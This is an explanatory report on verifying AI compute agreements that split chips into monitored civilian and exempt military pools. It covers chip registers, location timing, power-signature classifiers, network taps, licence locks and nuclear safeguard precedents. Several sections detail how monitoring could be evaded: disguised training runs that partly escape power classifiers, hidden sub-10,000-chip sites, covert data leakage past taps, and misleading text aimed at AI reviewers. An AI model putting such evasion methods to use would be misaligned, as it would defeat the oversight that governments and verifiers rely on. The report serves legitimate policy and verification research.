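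Between visits, a trusted server at a known place can help to verify a chip's location. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because networks can be slow for many reasons. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version, and in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

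Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary could distort the measurements, and the method can't locate chips that are in transit or in storage. If one site is split between two pools, timing can show that a chip is still in the right region, but not whether it is in the monitored hall or the exempt one next door. Military chips on a closed network could not reply.

### Counting a pool that inspectors cannot enter

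The simplest way to count the exempt pool is to ask its operator for a total. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, which would contain a developer's models and algorithms. An adversary could use a list of military data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also kept some of this information from the public. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START I arms treaty included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

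A declared total is only as reliable as the checks on it. Arms control offers a precedent for checking from outside a facility. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors permanently monitored the perimeter and gates of former missile factories without entering them. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases x-ray it. At an exempt data centre, inspectors could record the serial number of every chip that came in or went out.

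Chips are much harder to watch for than missiles. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a complete facility for 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and a few loose chips would fit in a car. Inspectors would therefore have to search almost everything that passed through the gate, which is hardly practical at a busy base. The military would probably have to put its exempt chips in a separate building with its own fence.

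Gate records also do not show which chips were already inside when the counting began. For a new building, inspectors could visit before the military moves in. The IAEA already inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms and piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. For an existing site, the military would have to allow one supervised count or ask the other side to trust its own figure.

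A site's electricity supply roughly limits how many chips it can run. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with a 28-megawatt supply could therefore run at most about 20,000 H100s at full power. The verifier would still need to know the type of chip, since newer ones do more work per watt.

Return requests could work here as well. Inspectors at the gate would name some serial numbers from the military's declaration, and soldiers would bring those chips out. In a pool of 20,000, a 1% sample would be 200 chips. The check could reveal that exempt chips had gone elsewhere, perhaps to a company's secret training run, but not that the building held chips the military had never declared.

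A verifier could look for extra chips by taking all the chips a country has made or imported, then subtracting those it has exported or destroyed and those in the monitored pool. The remainder is the exempt pool plus any hidden chips. But a small percentage error in the total can be as large as the remainder. Suppose a country has acquired 2 million H100-equivalents, give or take 5%, and inspectors have counted 1.9 million in the monitored pool. The remainder is 100,000, but so is the margin of error, so the true figure could be anything from zero to 200,000.

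The uncertainty is far greater for China's existing chips. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 65 times the size of a pool of 20,000. At present, subtraction could therefore detect only an enormous discrepancy. It could become useful once most chips in service have a serial number and a known history from the factory onwards.

### Sites that nobody has declared

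If records can't rule out hidden chips, a verifier has to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this works well for large sites and badly for small ones, mostly because of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers, although its computing equipment fits in about 2,000 square metres. That much cooling is unusual for a building that size and is visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and the cooling for a site with 100 looks like ordinary air conditioning.

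Electricity use becomes less distinctive in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone use about that much power.

The table compares their findings with the time that a hidden site would need for two sizes of training run at 40% utilisation.

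| Size of hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Prospects of finding it if nobody conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Very good |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Poor |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years | Very poor |

Deliberate concealment makes the chips harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot then be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

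The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single test, in which a program by Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, but the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

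Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious buildings only as supplements, partly because developers are learning to spread training over many small sites. They put more faith in tracing random samples of chips from the factory onwards and in encouraging employees to report violations, both of which can work however small the sites are.

### The smallest reversal that counting can reveal

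The smallest reversal that counting can reveal depends on whether the chips were ever on the register. If they were, inspectors can notice that they are missing without knowing where they went. A single check of 1% of the registered chips has a 95% chance of exposing a loss of about 300 chips. If the cloud company in the earlier example secretly moved 20,000 of its 100,000 monitored chips to an army base, the first check would almost certainly reveal it.

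A defence ministry could put 20,000 chips that were never registered in three undeclared sites, each smaller than the 10,000-chip sites that satellites find reliably, without changing any entry in the register. Baker and colleagues point out that a state intent on cheating will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it. A state with an unregistered stock would therefore leave its declared chips alone.

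Counting chips cannot enforce the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP against a state with hidden chips, because an undetected site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass that ceiling in three days. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be more realistic, since the same site would need ten months to reach it and the other side would have that long to hear of it from a defector or an intercepted message. But several hidden sites working together would need less time, and the same ceiling would allow stronger models each year as algorithms improved.

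*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts a similar limit. It assumes an agreement would cover all the largest data centres while violators might keep small secret ones, and still sees value in stopping the large sites from using forbidden methods. A register of civilian and military compute can likewise keep most of a country's chips in their declared pools, even if it can't prove that no other chips exist.

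Even a perfect register would not show that monitored chips had switched to military work without leaving their racks. Detecting that switch would require checking what the chips compute.

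## Checking that monitored chips do only declared work

Most proposals for checking what chips compute start with a declaration by the operator, for example that one group of chips trained a certain model from March to May while another answered customers' questions. The verifier must then confirm that the declared work took place and that the chips did nothing else. The second is harder because the verifier must account for every chip-hour, including hours the operator reports as idle.

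Some instruments check records of the computation, which are precise but contain the operator's secrets. Others measure the chips from outside, mainly through their electricity supply, which reveals less of that secret information but also gives weaker evidence of what the chips are doing.

### Snapshots and re-execution

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a design that later researchers still build on. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights.

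Inspectors choose some of the snapshots and ask the developer for the matching transcripts. A computing cluster that both sides trust then repeats short stretches of the training. If training one saved version of the model on the declared data produces the next saved version, that stretch of the transcript is accurate. A snapshot that fits no transcript means the chip was running an undeclared model.

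Inspectors would not need many snapshots. A pool of 100,000 H100s can complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, which is about 1% of a month's chip-hours. That share stays the same if the operator uses fewer chips for longer. If all chips save snapshots equally often and at random times, about 1% of the month's snapshots will come from the forbidden run, and a random sample of 300 will have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. For a run a tenth as large, inspectors would need about 3,000 snapshots for the same chance.

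Checking the transcripts is more difficult, and Shavit defined this problem without solving it. One obstacle is that chips round off numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations, so even an honest repeat can give a slightly different result. A verifier who accepts small differences leaves some room for false records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring system, proposes to remove the differences instead. The operator would record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is spread over the chips and the number of requests processed together. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the extra record-keeping is small.

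Snapshots also depend on software inside chips that the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even Nvidia's H100 cannot keep a sealed log, and that whoever runs the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. The paper explores a check that doesn't require trusting the chip or the host computer. The verifier sends the chip a heavy calculation and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. The paper presents these timings as indicators of use rather than proof.

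### Fingerprinting the traffic

A verifier who can't trust the chips can monitor the cables instead, because most results are useful only once they leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash of the data that pass through. A hash is a short string of digits. The same data always give the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can calculate the data from the hash. A verifier could still guess very short messages, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing longer stretches of data together.

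The operator sends the verifier only the hashes and keeps the data. It can't alter the data later, because they would no longer match the hashes. At any later time, the verifier can pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the data behind them. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust, because rival governments would suspect each other of tampering with the device. Simple glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side receives a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can recalculate every hash that goes to the verifier and confirm that no secrets travel with it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, and each must commit to its contribution before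 it sees the other's.

The data themselves would go into a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre. *A system overview* proposes a room with at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The operator brings in the data that match the chosen hashes, along with a record of what the chips were supposedly doing. Each cluster confirms the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed rules, for example that only models on an approved list may run. A verdict leaves the room only if all the clusters reach the same result, and it normally reveals only that the sample passed. An operator who can't produce the data fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, and investigators have to find out which.

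Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated the device in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips, all answering customers, would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, over 8,000 times as much. They expect specialised hardware to close the gap, since other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at 100 gigabits per second, and a large site could divide the work among many devices.

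The costs look modest. By their estimate, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year, on hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes wasteful formatting and no compression. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

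A larger problem is that the device records only what leaves the data centre, not what happens inside. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the operator of 200,000 chips could still smuggle out about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the computation exactly would shrink this leak, but the operator could still hide work that produces very small results. This matters especially for military use, because the answer to an intelligence question may be a single sentence. The verifier would also need evidence that the declared work left the chips no time for anything else.

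Training is harder to monitor than inference. According to *A system overview*, a few hundred chips that answer customers can work as a self-contained group behind one tap, a device that copies the traffic. In a training run, the tap would have to surround the whole cluster or read the much faster links inside it, and engineers are still testing whether they can do this on existing equipment. Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its data, but such proofs are still slow to produce. In one test that *A system overview* cites, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments).

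### Slowing the links between chips

Training involves so much traffic between chips that it is also possible to prevent some work instead of recording it. The slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of 128 chips would do this. Rough arithmetic shows why such links hinder training much more than inference.

If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, 128 chips produce about one megabyte of plain text per second. In ordinary large-scale training, the groups of chips have to share their corrections to the model after every step, one for each parameter. At two bytes per correction, a model with 100 billion parameters requires 200 gigabytes. A link with ten times the capacity needed for the text would take over five hours to carry that much data, whereas a training step normally takes seconds and a run needs thousands of them.

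The verifier would need physical access to install and watch such links, but would not need to see the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. A single group of chips could still train a model despite the limit, but slowly. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s need about seven and a half months to perform 10^24 FLOP, and over 60 years to perform 10^26.

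The limit will probably weaken as distributed training advances. Scher and Thiergart also focus on pre-training and accept that future agreements may need to cover post-training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Much of that computation is inference, so slow links would hinder it less than pre-training.

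Slow links therefore suit halls that run models for customers. Monitored halls where companies train large models need fast links, so the verifier has to rely on other instruments there.

### Measuring one chip's power

Training leaves a pattern in electricity use. In each step, the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. When the program updates the model's parameters, which never happens in inference, a single chip's power dips briefly. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a verifier could use such patterns to find hidden training.

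The most readily available source of data is the chip itself, since Nvidia's chips already report their power, temperature, memory use and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used the data to build a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into categories. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then improved the classifier. On the hardest cases that had not been used to develop it, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

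The method also mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, a verifier monitoring 100,000 chips that were doing no training would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs additional hardware to stop the operator from changing them.

Using the verifier's own probe avoids this last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings per second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered training and inference on 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

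Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training, even when the disguise was new to it. For the fourth, it detected only 48% to 88%, but adding an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no such examples. The verifier first records the chip's electric current while the chip does only declared work. After that, an alarm goes off whenever the current looks different. The operator must declare everything the chip will do, because any other work counts as an anomaly.

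Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 and fitted a model to three kinds of declared work: generating text, reading prompts and standing idle. On the test day, declared inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, though in 47 cases it was already in alarm when the episode began. In the others, the median delay before the alarm was 3 seconds. Declared work set off one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

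That false-alarm figure should be treated with some caution, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during declared inference, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour. Even one false alarm per monitor every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large site, because inspectors would receive over 11,000 an hour if each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor.

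The method also depends on a clean reference recording. With some flawed recordings, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly during legitimate work, so a verifier would notice the mistake. With another, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm during declared work. Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to witness the recording and to test the monitor with training they run themselves. These tests must closely resemble what an operator might hide, since a monitor can catch ordinary training and still miss a disguised version. The recording should also cover several days. In a small check using references from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

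An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also reacted to a run that did the computations of training but discarded every update, and so produced no model.

### From one chip to a data centre

The model in Kimpson's test had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the monitor, as a determined government would. The declared work was also unusually simple. A cloud company that offers hundreds of models would have to declare and record every kind of work its chips do, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows as the declaration gets longer.

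Verifiers may not get close enough to use such probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect the meters in a realistic agreement to measure the power supplied to a rack or a whole building. At that level, a large training run makes the power rise and fall about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and communicating. This rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a cable is congested, so the researchers wrote a program to track it.

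Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated one. A main job, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the peak power, and smaller training jobs accounted for the rest. In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training and raised a false alarm in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings per second.

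They also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1%. Some runs escaped all day, though practically none would have if each recording had given an independent chance of detection. The difference arises partly because the program has to use a stricter threshold over a longer period, and presumably also because a run that escapes detection in one recording tends to escape it in others. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

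These are the most encouraging results for a large site, but no one has yet repeated them with a real meter. The program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place. In principle the calculation is simple:

energy = (operations × energy per operation) + overhead

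The verifier can measure only total power draw, but the energy used per operation varies with the type of calculation, and the overhead varies with cooling and idle equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these variations on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, that was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, so the meter alone ruled out very little.

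The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, 15 times the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Power totals could not enforce that ceiling by themselves, but they could support other evidence in an agreement with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

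Imperfect instruments can still deter cheating if the verifier combines them. *A system overview* argues that a state that wants to stay in the agreement must keep its violations secret every time, since the verifier needs to catch it only once. If monthly checks each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret programme, the programme would have about a 1% chance of staying undetected for a year. The building-power simulation suggests that repeated checks of the same kind are not fully independent, so it is better to combine instruments that fail for different reasons, such as a power meter and a network tap.

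### What the instruments can establish about the two pools

An instrument's usefulness to an agreement that divides compute depends on which facts it can confirm about the monitored and exempt pools. The table assumes that the instruments work as their designers intend.

| Instrument | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and re-execution | Companies trained the declared models on the monitored chips, using the declared data | Who will use the finished models |
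| Network taps | Which data passed between the monitored pool and everything outside it, including an exempt hall next door | Hidden work whose results are very small |
| Slow links | Monitored and exempt chips can't efficiently share a large training run | Any inference, and training within one group |
| Current probe on a chip | When the chip stopped doing its declared work and when it resumed | What it did in between |
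| Power meter on a building | Whether a hall that should be doing inference is running a large training job | Who the inference is for |

The current probe would be especially useful where the same chips serve both pools at different times. If the ministry is allowed to use a group of chips for 70 hours a month, the probes could confirm that undeclared work began and ended when it should have, without recording what the work was. Where both pools share a building, a tap could show whether a model or training data crossed from one hall to the other.

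None of these instruments can determine from a physical signal what a computation is for. If the cloud company declares that its chips run an approved model for customers, and the army becomes a customer, the hashes still match and the repeated computations still agree, so every check confirms the declaration.

Only the sealed room gives access to the text of conversations. *A system overview* suggests that AI programs could read sampled conversations there and report whether any broke the rules. The programs might recognise a request to plan an air strike, but the draft acknowledges that deciding whether a conversation breaks the rules involves judgement. They would also have to withstand text written to mislead them. Checking would be easier if the parties defined the civilian pool by facts the instruments can verify, such as which models run, how much training takes place and when.

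The instruments that reveal the most are also the hardest for an operator to accept. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, which a company would want to protect even on civilian chips. A meter that reads a whole building's power twice a second poses much less of this risk than a probe that takes ten million readings per second from one chip. A defence ministry would probably insist that inspectors remove the probes and taps before it began its own work. The verifier would then know when the chips left the monitored pool, but not what they did afterwards.

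## Taking capacity out of oversight

Under most proposed designs, a developer could physically remove chips from monitoring, since it runs the building they are in. Its government determines whether it is allowed to, because only states sign treaties. Removing many registered chips without being detected would be difficult. The developer's ability to remove chips, its permission to do so and the difficulty of hiding the removal all change when the government itself wants the chips.

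### What a developer can do alone

Register checks, power meters and network taps would make it hard for the cloud company in the earlier example to secretly move 20,000 of its 100,000 monitored chips to military work, unless the chips kept running an approved model and only the customer changed.

The company could also openly stop cooperating. In a verification-only design, the monitoring equipment reports what the chips do but can't stop them. The company can unplug the probes or turn the inspectors away at any time, and the chips will work as well as before, but the verifier will see that the reports have stopped. Losing reports from a single chip means little, because chips break. But at the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a pool of 100,000 chips would lose only eight or nine a week, so ordinary faults would not explain losing reports from 20,000.

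The verifier then has a warning but no direct way to act on it. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s take about 35 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP and nearly five months to perform 10^26. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, the warning would arrive barely a day before the violation.

### Chips that need a licence to run

An enforcing design would give the verifier more control, because each chip would work only while it held a valid licence, a signed digital permission with an expiry date. A company that withdrew could use its chips until their licences expired, so the licence length would limit how much computing it could do. A pool of 100,000 H100s can perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week and 3.4 × 10^24 in a day. To keep the company below the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the licences would have to expire within seven hours. An overnight network failure that blocked renewals could then shut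 down an entire civilian data centre.

Aarne and Petrie also consider agreements in which the chips enforce a shared set of rules. Designated approvers, or a large majority of the parties, would have to agree to any change. Each update would expire after a limited time, and the chips would then fall back on a baseline set of rules. A withdrawal could be an update that, for example, lifts the limits on 20,000 named chips for eight months. When it expired, the limits would return without a further decision.

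How well such controls work depends on the agreement over who holds them. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. Alternatively, every new chip could need continuing approval from several countries, or the parties could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. The draft includes none of these measures.

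A defence ministry would have good reason to object to all of them, since its rival could switch off its chips during a war. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A possible compromise would be to give withdrawn chips a single licence for the whole agreed period. The rival could not switch them off partway through, but they would stop working when the period ended unless both sides renewed the licence.

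The locks also have to withstand an owner who wants to remove them. Aarne and Petrie expect some attackers to tamper with chips inside a known data centre and others to divert the chips to a secret one first, so they want devices that disable themselves when opened. If rivals can't agree on one design, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Chips already in use have no such locks, so for now their operators could withdraw them from oversight at will.

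### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

Nuclear inspectors have had rules for withdrawing material for military use for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections, on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The NPT forbids these states to build nuclear weapons, but not to power submarines with reactors. The committee that negotiated the terms of safeguards therefore had to provide for material in permitted military use, as explained by VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna.

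Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, lets a state suspend safeguards on nuclear material for military uses other than nuclear weapons. The state must first tell the agency about the activity and make clear that it has not already promised to keep the material for peaceful use, and that it will not make nuclear weapons from it while safeguards are suspended. The two then agree on an arrangement specifying, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

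The agency has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. In effect, inspectors can negotiate how a navy accounts for its fuel, but the agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

Paragraph 14 sets no maximum quantity, but the same model agreement limits another kind of exemption, which a state can request for small amounts of material. Material exempted this way can include no more than one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium at any time. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so five kilograms at 20% would fill the allowance. A cap in H100-equivalents would similarly weight chips by their speed.

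No state has yet completed an arrangement under paragraph 14, which appears as Article 14 in individual agreements. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks with the agency, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. According to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026), Australia was still holding consultations in June 2026 on the programme's new facilities and on how to define the area for which inspectors will keep accounts.

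South Korea gave formal notice in September that it wanted to begin talks, and it aims to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the main difficulty was letting the IAEA verify that no material goes to weapons while protecting military secrets. The official also said the arrangement was effectively a precondition for getting fuel, because Washington would not supply a country that had not satisfied the IAEA. South Korea therefore has a practical reason to negotiate as well as a legal one. A country that makes its own AI chips would be under less pressure to negotiate.

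The parties also disagree about who may approve an arrangement. In November China's ambassador argued that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS partners have promised to bring Australia's arrangement to the board for "appropriate action", according to the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). That could mean the board must approve the text or only take note of it. An agreement on compute should settle in advance who must approve exemptions, since the United States and China would be asking for them.

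### Facilities that nuclear-armed states can take back

The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some of their civilian facilities for them, partly to reassure other countries. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says the American offer shows that inspections don't put any country's nuclear industry at an economic disadvantage.

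These voluntary offers are much easier to reverse. The agreement between the United States and the IAEA covers all facilities except those with "direct national security significance". The United States lists the covered facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The United States can remove any facility from the list as it sees fit. If the facility is under inspection, the United States must give advance notice of the removal date and of the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside, except in "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define. The United States can also withdraw material from a facility that stays on the list, and safeguards on that material end when it leaves.

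The inspectors' stated objective is to detect withdrawals that break these terms, and they can't object to one that complies. This is the closest nuclear equivalent to letting an operator leave monitoring whenever its government wishes, as long as it says so.

Britain has a similar right. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018), it can withdraw material or remove all or part of a facility for national security reasons, if it gives advance notice. It must also tell the agency when material no longer needs the exclusion.

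In practice, Britain now takes very little nuclear material out of oversight. *Withdrawals for 2025*, a table from the British nuclear regulator, ONR, lists 29 notifications. Twenty-six were for a total of 408 kilograms of depleted uranium in shielded containers that defence sites borrowed while replacing spent radioactive sources. The other three covered about five grams of material for laboratory analysis. Nobody withdrew enriched uranium. ONR has to approve each withdrawal and publishes the quantities and reasons every year.

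A state can therefore have a broad right of withdrawal and make only small, well-documented use of it. But Britain already had nuclear weapons and military facilities of its own, so it had little need to take civilian material. A defence ministry short of AI chips would have a much stronger reason to use such a right.

### India's separation plan

India had no boundary between its civilian and military nuclear work, because its weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power and the two shared facilities. In a 2006 plan that opened the way to nuclear trade with other countries, India undertook to separate them. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) acknowledged that identifying purely civilian facilities was a particular challenge. It weighed each facility's activities, location and importance to national security, and called the choice "solely an Indian determination".

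India's plan to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities placed 14 of 22 power reactors under inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service. It left out eight Indian-designed reactors and most enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* finds a third group in addition to the plan's two categories, made up of civilian facilities that are not under safeguards, and says the relationships between the groups are not transparent. A similar middle group could easily develop among AI data centres, such as commercial sites that occasionally take military contracts.

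India gave up more freedom over its declared facilities than the nuclear powers had given up over theirs. American officials emphasised that safeguards on these facilities would be permanent. The preamble to India's agreement with the IAEA includes an assurance against withdrawing safeguarded material from civilian use at any time. In return, India expected reliable access to foreign fuel. Under the same preamble, India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if those supplies fail. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether such measures could include ending safeguards.

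For compute, the equivalent bargain would be permanent monitoring in exchange for a reliable supply of chips. This would suit countries that import their chips, but if an exporter later cut them off, they would have a reason to withdraw the monitored chips from oversight.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Paragraph 14 works in theory because the permitted use differs from the forbidden one. To make a bomb from the uranium in a submarine's reactor, a state would have to take it out. Chips withdrawn for military AI, however, could carry out the training run that the agreement limits with no change to the equipment. A state could promise not to do this, as states promise not to make weapons from submarine fuel, but the permitted and forbidden uses of the chips would look the same from outside.

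Nuclear material also leaves more evidence than chips do. Inspectors can weigh it and measure its composition, and a bomb uses up a known amount. Training a dangerous model uses up none of the chip's material. Recovering every chip would not undo the violation, because the model may already be elsewhere.

There is also less time to negotiate a withdrawal of compute. Australia and the IAEA can spend years on an arrangement for submarine fuel because the submarines take even longer to build, but a large training run can be over in a month. If negotiating a withdrawal of compute took years, a government in a crisis would act without permission.

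The right to withdraw facilities transfers least well to an AI agreement. When a recognised nuclear power withdraws a civilian reactor from oversight, it can do little that it could not do before, and the NPT's limits on other countries remain in place. An AI agreement would aim to restrain the United States and China themselves. If either country could withdraw a data centre from oversight at will, the agreement would restrict that country only for as long as it wanted.

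### Leaving the treaty

Taking some chips out of monitoring is different from leaving the agreement, although treaties use the word "withdrawal" for both. A state that can't get an exemption for its chips may decide to leave. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows only very small groups of chips outside monitored facilities, so a state that wanted an exempt pool of any useful size would in effect have to leave.

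A state may leave the agreement if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer all its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Even then, the other parties may use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

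Scher and colleagues say these conditions go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. Those treaties let a departing state keep its weapons programme, its factories and its experts. The draft requires the state to give up the equipment it presumably wants to use. The state might well refuse, and without locks on the chips, the other parties would have to rely on pressure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

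The year of notice protects the other parties only if monitoring continues throughout. If the state expelled inspectors on the first day, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP before the notice expired.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months instead. He considers a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to match the treaty's leading members and is starting to build a data centre for the chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would need to be free of the limits within that time to stay ahead. He notes that construction may become faster.

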